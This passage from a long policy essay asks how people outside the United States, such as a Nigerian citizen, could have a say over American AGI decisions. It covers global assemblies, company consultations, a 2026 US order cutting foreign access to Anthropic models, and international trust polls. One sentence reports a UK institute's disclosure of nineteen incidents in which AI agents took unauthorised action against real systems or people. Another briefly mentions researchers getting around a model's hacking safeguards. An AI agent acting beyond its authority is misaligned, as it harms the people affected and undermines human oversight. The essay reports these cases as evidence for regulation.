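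If the other 192 UN members each sent one delegate to the House, these visitors would sit alongside its 435 voting members. Countries could share delegates by region, but the United States would still have little reason to agree. It would gain some influence over Nigerian law, for example, from a seat in Nigeria's legislature, in exchange for a House seat that could give Nigerians a voice on a technology that might put everyone at risk.

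American history is also discouraging. An 1835 treaty promised the Cherokee Nation a delegate in the House. The Cherokee government named Kimberly Teehee in 2019, but six years later the House had still not seated her.

Even a delegate who took her seat might have no decision about AGI to debate, because a company can train one without Congress's approval. For AGI, it would make more sense to exchange seats on whatever body reviews models before release. Its foreign members would need to see secret test results, which the United States might share with Germany but would be much less likely to share with Nigeria.

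### Who may speak for people who did not elect them?

Neither Ngozi nor any other Nigerian will have voted for most of the people who claim to speak for her in Washington. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward treats this kind of proxy representation as a claim that other people can accept or reject. Suppose a charity tells Congress that it speaks for Nigerian workers and that they want a ban on AGI. Its description of the workers may be wrong. Some of them may care more about getting cheap access to AGI.

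For Saward, the democratic legitimacy of the charity's claim depends mainly on whether the people it says it speaks for accept the claim over time, when they can hear about it and are free to reject it. Even if Congress believed the charity, that would not make the claim legitimate. Nigerian workers' silence is weak evidence of acceptance if they have never heard of the charity.

In *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017), Laura Montanaro, another political theorist, developed tests for self-appointed representatives. She asks whether the affected people can authorise the representative and hold it to account without an election, for example by joining it, criticising it publicly or leaving it for a rival. She also distinguishes these people from the supporters who give the representative its power. A charity may depend on donors in Boston while speaking for workers in Lagos, and if the two groups disagree,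 the charity has a reason to listen to the donors.

Some organisations do better on these tests. In 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi who had moderated content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. Its members can choose its leaders and leave, so it has a good claim to speak for them, though a much weaker claim to speak for Kenyans who have never done that work.

Diaspora groups often know their home country well and, unlike most charities working abroad, may have many members who can vote in American elections. But people who left a country can want different things from those who stayed. Ahmed Chalabi, an Iraqi exile, led an American-funded group that claimed to speak for Iraqis and pressed for the 2003 invasion. When Iraqis voted in December 2005, his list won no seats in parliament. A Nigerian American group could reduce this danger by regularly consulting people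 in Nigeria and publishing their answers, including those it disliked.

Allied governments would find it especially hard to pass Montanaro's tests, because they answer to their own voters and not to Nigerians. The African Union, which joined the G20 in 2023, has a better claim to speak for them, because Nigerians elect a government that belongs to it. A coalition that wanted to hear from outsiders could invite the African Union to speak at its meetings instead of relying on members to guess what Africans wanted.

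An unelected advocate can be useful without passing these tests. A scientist in California who discovers that a model could kill people in Lagos should say so, whether or not anyone there asked her to. Decision-makers should treat her warning as evidence of the danger, but not as proof that Nigerians have given their views.

### A worldwide lottery

A mini-public avoids self-appointment by choosing its members at random. In 2021 a group of researchers and campaigners organised the Global Assembly, a mini-public of 100 people who discussed the climate crisis around the time of the UN summit in Glasgow. They chose the members as follows:

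1. A computer picked 100 points on a map of the world at random, with more populated places more likely to come up.

2. Local organisations near each point recruited several people who were willing to take part. This produced 675 candidates.

3. A second lottery chose 100 of them so that the whole group roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, education and opinion on climate change.

The members met online for about 68 hours, with the help of interpreters, and received a small payment. They then published a declaration, which the governments in Glasgow had not promised to answer.

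At current populations, 100 random points would give India about 18 members, China 17, the United States four and Nigeria three. The draw would have a 35 percent chance of including nobody from Germany and a 5 percent chance of including nobody from Nigeria. Local recruitment adds bias, because organisers tend to reach people they already know and busy people often refuse.

An assembly on AGI could use the same method, with opinion on AI replacing opinion on climate change in the second lottery. It might consider whether a company should release a particular model and, if so, on what conditions. Members would need independent experts to explain the test results and enough time to question the company.

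### What AI companies have asked the public

Meta has held several Community Forums on AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, runs the Global Dialogues, online consultations that are shorter but cover many more countries. It also worked with Anthropic in 2023 to ask Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. OpenAI held a similar exercise on its Model Spec in 2025.

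| Exercise | Participants | Countries | Subject | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | How chatbots should behave | Advice to Meta |
| Meta Community Forum, 2024 | Nearly 900 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How AI agents should behave | Advice to Meta |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 a round | More than 60 | Changes each round | No company bound by it |
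| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 | United States | Rules for a chatbot | Experimental model trained on the result, and one rule added to Claude |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 | Many | The Model Spec | Some changes adopted, others declined |

After the 2023 discussions, most participants in each country thought Meta's chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers if users knew about this. In 2024 participants supported AI agents that remembered earlier conversations, as long as users kept control, and they preferred agents adapted to their own culture over a standard version. In 2025 Stanford also organised a forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, with participants from the United States and India. The Global Dialogues found that people tended to trust chatbots more than the companies that made them.

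Anthropic's exercise had the clearest effect. Participants cast more than 38,000 votes on proposed rules, and the company trained an experimental model on the rules they supported. It later added a principle about respecting disability rights to the instructions for Claude, its commercial model. This shows that members of the public can help write a model's values, but the participants were American. Ngozi could have taken part in the 2024 Meta forum, which included Nigeria, but its results were only advisory.

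Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose something much more ambitious. They would record what every human being wants from the future, after careful thought, in a giant table with one row for each person, and would use it to guide powerful institutions and AI systems. No survey could fill in such a table completely, but even a perfect one would leave a difficult choice. Imagine that three people rate two options from −10 to 10:

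| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the AGI now | 9 | 8 | −10 | 2.3 |
| Wait a year | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.7 |

Releasing it now wins by majority vote and has the higher average. Waiting wins if the rule is to avoid the worst result for any one person. Konya and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of rule open. Whoever chose the rule would have a lot of power over the result, so people would need a say in that choice as well as being included in the table.

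### Who sets the question, and who can ignore the answer

None of the exercises in the table asked whether the company should build AGI. Meta asked how its products should behave, which is a reasonable question to ask customers but assumes the products will exist. A sponsor can avoid answers that would be expensive to act on by choosing the question itself.

The German-speaking region of Belgium has a good solution to this problem. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens has decided what the next citizens' assembly will discuss. Its members are chosen by lottery from people who served in earlier assemblies. The regional parliament has to respond to each assembly's recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them. A permanent world council could likewise decide that the next assembly should discuss whether to build AGI at all, even if AI companies would prefer a narrower topic,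 such as chatbots.

A sponsor with no duty to respond can ignore the answer it receives. Even a public promise may not be enough. In 2019 President Macron told 150 randomly chosen French citizens that he would pass their climate proposals on "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the government's own regulators. They produced 149, but he rejected three and the government weakened many others. The members had no power to enforce their proposals, and when they met again in 2021 they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had followed them.

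### Can a hundred people stand for eight billion?

The accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on its own size, not the population's. If 100 people were a random sample of humanity, their support for a proposal would usually be within about 10 percentage points of the world's. With 1,000 people, the margin would be about three points.

A group of 100 can therefore recognise a clear majority but not a narrow one. If 55 percent of humanity opposed releasing an AGI, there would be about a 13 percent chance that fewer than half of the members opposed it. If 75 percent of humanity opposed it, at least two-thirds of the members would almost certainly oppose it too. It makes sense to require a large majority before an assembly's vote has legal effect.

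These figures describe opinions at the start, which members may change as they learn. A small assembly may also miss important perspectives. A people making up 1 percent of humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of having no member. The assembly could partly make up for this by hearing witnesses from groups the lottery missed.

An assembly can also represent people accurately without having their permission. Ngozi would have one chance in 81 million of being chosen for a given assembly. If there were one every year for 40 years, her chance of being chosen at least once would be only about one in two million. An equal chance is fair, and it is more than she has in an American election, but she would almost certainly never be chosen.

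### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks it would be wrong to let such assemblies decide for everyone else. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that the members may resemble the population at first but no longer do so after weeks of learning about the issue and changing their minds. Suppose Ngozi opposes the release of an AGI and the assembly votes for it. She can't tell whether she would have changed her mind too or stayed in the minority. Lafont argues that if Ngozi has to accept the result anyway, she is deferring blindly to strangers she cannot hold to account.

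One defense of deferring to a global assembly on AGI is that people already defer to juries without thinking of it as a loss of self-government. But a jury applies a law that voters can change, while the assembly would decide something more like the law itself. If it published its evidence, its reasons and the arguments of its minority, Ngozi could judge whether it had taken her view seriously, but she still couldn't reverse its decision.

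Another option is to let everyone vote on what the assembly recommends. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66 percent of voters approved the constitutional change the following year. In British Columbia, 58 percent of voters supported an assembly's plan for a new electoral system in 2005, but it needed 60 percent to pass. There is no global referendum for voting on an assembly's recommendations about AGI, and organising one would raise most of the difficulties of a world parliament again.

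Even without an assembly, Ngozi has to defer to American officials and company directors whom she can't remove, most of whom have never had to consider what life is like in Lagos. An assembly that included three Nigerians would be an improvement, even if she had to defer to it as well. However, a company could use the assembly's approval to silence critics abroad by saying that humanity had agreed.

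Lafont's objection is therefore strongest against an assembly that could approve an AGI on humanity's behalf, because its members would be accepting a risk of death for people who never agreed to it. An assembly that could only object or demand more time would not claim to consent for anyone. Delay has drawbacks too, but unlike a catastrophe, a company can reverse the decision by releasing the model later. Lafont supports using mini-publics to challenge decisions and start public debate, which fits this limited role.

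### What would turn advice into a say

A laboratory could turn a forum into a real hearing by promising to hold it before it makes a decision, to let the members choose the question, and to show them the safety results with dangerous details removed. If the laboratory also had to answer each recommendation in public before going ahead, people abroad would get a justification they could contest.

To give a global assembly something close to a veto, the company would have to give up some control. Its bylaws could require it to postpone a release for six months if two-thirds of the assembly object, and prevent it from removing that rule without the assembly's agreement. The company would also have to give somebody outside it the right to enforce the rule in court. Otherwise the promise would be no stronger than OpenAI's old plan to let people around the world elect a governance board.

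Companies worried about losing their lead could reduce the delay by combining the assembly with staged release. Seger and colleagues describe staged release as putting out increasingly powerful versions of a model and studying how people use each one before releasing the next. The assembly could meet while the company studied the latest version. This would work less well for an AGI that was dangerous before anyone outside the company had used it, so the assembly would have to meet before the company trained such a model.

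The US government could apply these duties to every American developer, and to itself if it ran the project. Congress could require a global assembly before any AGI was approved, open the approval to comments from abroad, and let courts suspend an approval if officials had ignored the assembly or the comments. A later Congress could repeal the law, so outsiders would be safer if a treaty contained the same duties. Allied governments could make those duties a condition of joining a coalition without claiming to speak for Ngozi.

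## What US decisions on access to AI in 2026 show about people abroad

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. It had no duty to consult people abroad. The order and what followed bear on a factual question that divides the positions in this debate, which is whether American control of advanced AI already governs people in other countries or only affects them.

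### The order of 12 June

Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair them and the hackers who exploit them. Fable 5 is a version for the public with safeguards against hacking. Anthropic released it on 9 June, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days later, PBS reported, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company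 could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for all its customers, Americans included, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed online.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. An unnamed official gave another reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the technology had to stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The official added that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable. Both accounts may be true if officials changed their minds.

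Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Lawyers also questioned the government's authority to impose them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in three opinions since 2009 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. The law firm found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner regardless of country, but accepted that the public record gave some support to fears of foreign military intelligence.

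That fear is a clearer reason to keep the models from Russian spies than from British nurses. The government could answer that a company that can't check its users' nationality can't tell which of them are spies.

### Britain and the G7 ask for access

G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 June. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. The New York Post quoted an unnamed American official calling an exemption for any other country "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) cites a Telegraph report for the much-repeated remark that Britain had "zero chance", which came from one unnamed source. Officials had indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for the whole world than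 for allies alone.

Later events supported the reports, though none of this amounts to a formal refusal. Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* describes talks in which several governments asked Lutnick to widen access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Ten days later he approved some trusted partners, and they were American organisations.

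At the summit, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but the leaders made no binding decision, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Canada welcomed the idea. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had reportedly warned the other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

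### How the government lifted the restrictions

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. A Nigerian engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the model while the British government still could not. On the same day OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, of which there were about 20, according to an Associated Press report in AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI called the limit temporary and said it should not become the normal way to release a model. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing who got access without any law, process or oversight.

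Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for releasing future models. But he reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to the Reuters report *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, published on techpartner.news.

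| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public worldwide | Selected organisations |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public worldwide | Selected organisations, including some abroad |

The Pentagon and other US agencies kept using Anthropic's most advanced technology while the models were offline for customers, according to officials and company executives quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

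### Choosing and testing the next models

The government continued to help decide who could use the strongest models. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now choosing which organisations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House described the companies' participation as voluntary.

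In September the US government reportedly asked that American agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release in June. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Companies take part in the institute's tests voluntarily, so Britain could not require Anthropic to submit the model.

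The order of testing matters outside Britain too, because the institute publishes some of what it finds. In July it disclosed nineteen incidents, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) cite this disclosure in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* to explain why countries that build no frontier models still need rules for them. Ngozi can read the institute's reports but not the classified results of American tests. If an ally's inspectors lose access, people in countries without their own inspectors also lose a source of warnings.

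In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen without other governments taking part. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

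An understanding between the two leading AI powers could make everyone safer, as nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow did, but it would give nobody else a say. Britain, a US ally, had no place in these talks. China had one because it can build advanced AI itself, even though it was one of the countries Lutnick had named as a danger in June.

### Ruled, harmed or neither

For most people abroad, the June order probably did not amount to rule over them or do them serious harm. Fable had been public for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it. Ngozi could still use Anthropic's older models, OpenAI's models or a Chinese one. The Council on Foreign Relations put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones, a gap that would make little difference to someone drafting a letter. Some of those Chinese models have open weights, so Washington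 could not have switched them off.

Access could matter a great deal to someone defending a computer network. If American engineers use Mythos to find a flaw in a widely used database and its developer publishes a fix, a hospital in Lagos can install it too. But nobody in the United States is likely to check a payment system that only Nigerian banks use. If hackers got a comparable model first, those banks would be more exposed than American ones. The official who wanted American defences strengthened first was accepting some of that risk on their behalf. However, if Fable's safeguards really were weak, taking it offline also protected the banks.

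The order gives less support to the claim that the United States already rules people abroad. Lutnick instructed Anthropic, and only Anthropic faced penalties. Ngozi would have broken no law by using Fable if it had still been online, and withholding a product differs from forcing someone to do something. The clearest case of such rule was inside the United States. A Nigerian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office lives under American law and pays American tax but cannot vote, and the government barred her from her own employer's models because of her nationality.

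Dana and Ngozi lost access to the same model, but Americans had more ways to object. Members of Congress questioned the new use of export law in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Neither the letter nor the lawsuit visibly decided the outcome, since Lutnick lifted the controls after negotiating with Anthropic. One phone call or meeting with Amazon's chief executive appears to have had more effect than anything either woman could have done.

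The evidence from 2026 mostly shows that US decisions affected people abroad. It also shows that the US government could cut off the whole world within hours, without consulting anyone outside the country. This did not amount to rule because people had alternatives. If Fable had been an AGI that Nigeria's hospitals and businesses depended on, with no rival a few months behind, the same letter would have given Lutnick a power over Nigerians' lives that their own government could not match.

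### What other governments can still regulate

Other governments also kept their laws. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the European Union. They recorded rules on assessing severe risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least three of these four kinds. Nigeria and Kenya were drafting duties for AI providers that were among the most demanding in the study.

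But only 22 percent of the provisions were legally binding. Most binding duties fell on businesses that use AI or sell services built on it. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every testing body in the study lacked the power to act on its findings.

People disagree about whether a large market can change how an American company builds its models. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that it mostly cannot, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra safety documents only for Europe. They also cite the opposing view that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code may apply those measures worldwide. If so, European rules already protect Ngozi a little, though Europeans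 wrote them for themselves.

Governments may also hesitate to use the powers they have. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). This shows that British officials were worried about the American reaction, though not that Burnham changed any policy. The European Commission was more defiant. Its spokesman said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", while also hoping for access to Mythos.

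National regulation gives a country much more power to refuse AI than to obtain it. Nigeria can ban Fable from its schools or attach conditions to its use in hospitals, but no Nigerian law can make Anthropic supply it if the US government forbids it. The power to refuse is valuable to people who fear that AI will harm them where they live, but it doesn't help those who fear being left without a technology that everyone else has.

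### What a promise of access is worth

Less than four months after Kratsios urged other governments to adopt American AI, the same administration issued an order cutting foreigners off from the best of it. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their export programme. Kerry argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) that the order treated allies as adversaries and would push them to do the same. He counted 46 countries already putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own.

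In the government's defence, it had never legally promised anyone access, and it restored Fable to the whole world in less than three weeks. American companies want foreign customers, which gives the government a reason to keep ordinary products on sale. That reason is weaker for a model that confers a military or security advantage. Mythos 5 had never been in general use, so there was no general access to restore. Promises to share AGI concern a technology much more like Mythos than a chatbot.

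According to Fortune, Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. People abroad had no part in those talks on restoring access, and their access now depends partly on whether a company they don't control keeps promises it made to a government they didn't elect. This is good reason to doubt that American goodwill alone can secure the benefits of AGI for them.

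### Allies and outsiders

The June order put Britain and Nigeria in the same legal position. As a US ally, Britain could raise the matter with American officials at a summit of a group that Nigeria does not belong to, but it could not veto the order, and Starmer left without an exemption.

Allies did better once the government was choosing who could use the strongest model. Axios reported that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which provides Mythos for defending computer systems, was due to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Most of the roughly 190 countries outside the US would still have no organisation in the project. The United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, asked that "trusted partners" help set the controls instead of having them imposed. The UAE is not a democracy, so the group of countries with privileged access need not be the democratic one that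 defenders of a coalition describe.

In the reported talks, allies asked for access for themselves, with Starmer seeking a British exemption and the G7 governments seeking one for trusted partners. Outsiders got Fable back only because Lutnick lifted the controls for everyone. Allied pressure may have contributed to that decision, though he gave Anthropic's commitments as the reason. If the pressure did contribute, Ngozi benefited because the United States had refused to treat its allies differently. If Starmer had won his exemption in June, Britain would have had less reason to press for lifting the ban on everyone else.

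## What people outside the United States think of American leadership in AI

Many defences of US control assume that people abroad would accept it, or at least prefer it to Chinese control. Pollsters tested part of that assumption in 2025 and 2026 when they asked people in dozens of countries whom they trusted on AI and what they thought of American leadership.

### Pew's 2026 survey

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 and found pessimism about AI's effect on both jobs and economic inequality (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). In Australia, South Korea and the United States, roughly seven in ten adults or more expected AI to cost jobs over the next two decades. These expectations may be wrong, but many people abroad already think they have a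 stake in AI.

Pew asked its question about trust in only 12 countries and regions, according to *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. The question was whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. Seven of the places surveyed were middle-income countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) gives their median results, meaning the figure for the middle country when all seven are ranked: 43 percent trusted China, 35 percent the United States and 34 percent the European Union. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China most. CGTN's headline emphasizes China's lead, but the median for China was still below 50 percent.

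When Pew surveyed 25 countries a year earlier, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI and 27 percent trusted China. The increase in China's median by 2026 may only reflect which countries Pew asked, since none of the five places that preferred China that year was in the earlier survey. The median share of people more concerned than excited about AI also rose, from 34 to 37 percent, but again the two sets of countries differ. The published figures can't show whether opinion of American regulation of AI changed in any country.

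### The 2025 results by country

The earlier survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), has the fullest country results. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in March. It asked how much they trusted the United States "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively", with the options a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure. It also asked this about China, the EU and the respondent's own country.

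The table counts answers of "a lot" and "some" as trust. It first lists the allies in MacAskill's proposed coalition, except New Zealand, which Pew did not survey. The next 17 countries are not among the coalition's proposed founders. Pew surveyed roughly 1,200 people in each country, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

| Country | Trust US (%) | Distrust US (%) | Trust China (%) | Trust EU (%) | Trust own country (%) |
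|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 58 | 26 | 21 | 53 | 55 |
| Japan | 41 | 32 | 7 | 43 | 41 |
| United Kingdom | 37 | 48 | 24 | 56 | 57 |
| Netherlands | 35 | 56 | 25 | 68 | 68 |
| Canada | 33 | 56 | 17 | 57 | 64 |
| Germany | 33 | 56 | 23 | 71 | 70 |
| Australia | 30 | 67 | 15 | 59 | 65 |
| Median of these seven allies | 35 | 56 | 21 | 57 | 64 |
| Nigeria | 79 | 11 | 79 | 72 | 46 |
| Israel | 70 | 22 | 22 | 54 | 72 |
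| India | 64 | 17 | 27 | 44 | 89 |
| Kenya | 62 | 18 | 61 | 58 | 54 |
| Hungary | 56 | 32 | 43 | 56 | 56 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 33 | 64 | 58 | 74 |
| South Africa | 50 | 35 | 57 | 42 | 64 |
| Greece | 37 | 58 | 34 | 38 | 22 |
| Poland | 37 | 52 | 13 | 44 | 53 |
| Argentina | 35 | 41 | 39 | 31 | 33 |
| Brazil | 35 | 45 | 32 | 26 | 36 |
| Spain | 34 | 56 | 31 | 61 | 55 |
| Italy | 32 | 52 | 33 | 42 | 37 |
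| Sweden | 25 | 58 | 15 | 54 | 55 |
| Mexico | 24 | 60 | 38 | 35 | 50 |
| Turkey | 23 | 66 | 32 | 36 | 60 |
| France | 21 | 71 | 17 | 47 | 47 |
| Median of these 17 countries | 37 | 45 | 33 | 44 | 54 |
| Seven middle-income countries, 2026 (median) | 35 | not reported | 43 | 34 | not reported |

In 15 of the 24 foreign countries, fewer people trusted the United States to regulate AI than distrusted it. Among Americans, 44 percent trusted their own country to do so and 47 percent did not. In eight of the foreign countries, including South Korea, India and Nigeria, people were more likely than Americans to trust the United States.

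### Whether allied publics are more trusting

In the 2025 results, people in the allied countries, which are likely to join an American project, did not trust the United States more than people in the other countries did. The median level of trust was 35 percent among the allies and 37 percent among the others, and distrust was higher among the allies. Weighted by population, trust was about 39 percent among the allies and 55 percent among the others. India accounts for much of that difference, but without it the figure for the others is still about 46 percent. The share of people with a lot of trust in the United States was at most 13 percent in each of the seven allied countries, and only 3 percent in Australia.

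MacAskill's list of founders is only one possibility, and a real coalition might well include France, Italy or Poland. But even if all seven of the other European countries joined, median trust would still be lower among the members, at about 35 percent, than in the ten countries outside, at 52 percent.

Outsiders look less enthusiastic in the 2026 figures. None of MacAskill's allies is a middle-income country, so the seven middle-income countries in that survey would all start outside his coalition. Their median trust in the United States was 35 percent, the same as the allies' in 2025. It seems safest to conclude that allied publics trust the United States no more than outsiders do, and may trust it less.

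The allies differ from the other countries much more clearly in their views of China. People in all seven trusted the United States more than China by at least 10 points, and South Koreans did so by 37. The same was true in only five of the other 17 countries, while Indonesians and Mexicans trusted China more by at least 10 points. The argument that an American AGI would be better than a Chinese one therefore appeals most to the people a coalition would include, and less to many of those who would have to live with the coalition's decisions without being members.

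Distrust among US allies could still help outsiders a little. A German government whose voters mostly distrust American regulation of AI would have a political reason to insist on a veto. But those voters trust their own government to regulate AI, so they may be content with a veto that protects only Germany.

### Trust in Nigeria and Kenya

Nigerians trusted the United States more than any other nationality in the survey did, at 79 percent. But the same share trusted China, 72 percent trusted the EU, and only 46 percent trusted Nigeria. Kenyans also trusted all three foreign powers more than their own country, and to a similar degree. These answers look more like general goodwill towards foreign regulators, or disappointment with domestic ones, than a preference for American leadership.

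Many of these respondents also knew very little about the subject. In Kenya, 49 percent had heard nothing about AI, yet 80 percent gave an opinion on American regulation of it, so at least a quarter of Kenyans gave an opinion on something they had first heard of from Pew's interviewers. The interviewers said that AI was designed to learn human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Someone could reasonably trust the United States to regulate such technology and still object to American control of a system that might replace nearly all paid work.

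Young Nigerians had heard more about AI than older ones, and they also trusted the United States more. Among those under 35, 82 percent trusted it, compared with 65 percent of those aged 50 and over. This may have more to do with how young people feel about America than with what they know about AI, but it is a reason not to dismiss Nigerians' answers as ignorance or assume they would lose their trust if they learned more.

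### American products and American power

People may also trust an American product without trusting the American government. Public First, a London consultancy, polled 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, though China did worse on trust (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). Outside the United States, 19 percent distrusted an American AI model, compared with a median of 48 percent who distrusted American regulation in Pew's 2025 survey. The countries and questions differed, so the size of the gap means little. But people have an obvious reason to distinguish the product from the government, because they can stop using a chatbot they dislike.

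*China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of Public First's respondents believed AI would transform the world. Most of them seem to have been wrong about who was leading, since the strongest public models were American. This affects how to interpret their trust, because a person who thinks China is ahead may welcome American AI as competition for the leader but might feel differently about an American monopoly.

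The Rockefeller Foundation's survey, conducted in 34 countries in July and August 2026, more directly measured comfort with American leadership and trust in global institutions. It covered leadership in general, not only in AI. Ruberry (2026), in *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*, quotes the survey's commissioner as saying that people discussing global problems "are no longer asking what do the Americans think". The interviews took place after the June order on Anthropic's models, which could have influenced the answers, but so could wars, tariffs and many other events that year. The fall in trust in both powers also suggests that people who turn away from the United States will not necessarily be content with Chinese leadership, or the reverse.

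### How much depends on the president

Trust in the United States to regulate AI varies with people's opinion of the country and their politics. In Turkey, 57 percent of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those who did not. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the political right trusted it, compared with 15 percent on the left. Americans were also split, with 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusting their own country.

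Opinion of the United States has since worsened. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. Razdan's *New poll shows eroding global trust in Trump and America* (2026) reports that only 23 percent had confidence in Donald Trump to do the right thing in world affairs. Confidence was also low in allied countries. News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026) puts it at 25 percent in Japan, 22 percent in South Korea and 18 percent in Australia.

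Two other questions in the same survey are closer to the dispute over AGI. A trustee would at least have to consider other countries' interests, and only 8 percent of Swedes, 10 percent of French people and 26 percent of Britons thought the United States did. Majorities in 16 of the 17 middle-income countries said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs (Pew Research Center, 2026). The median share who said this in those countries was 75 percent for the United States and 45 percent for China, according to Asia Times.

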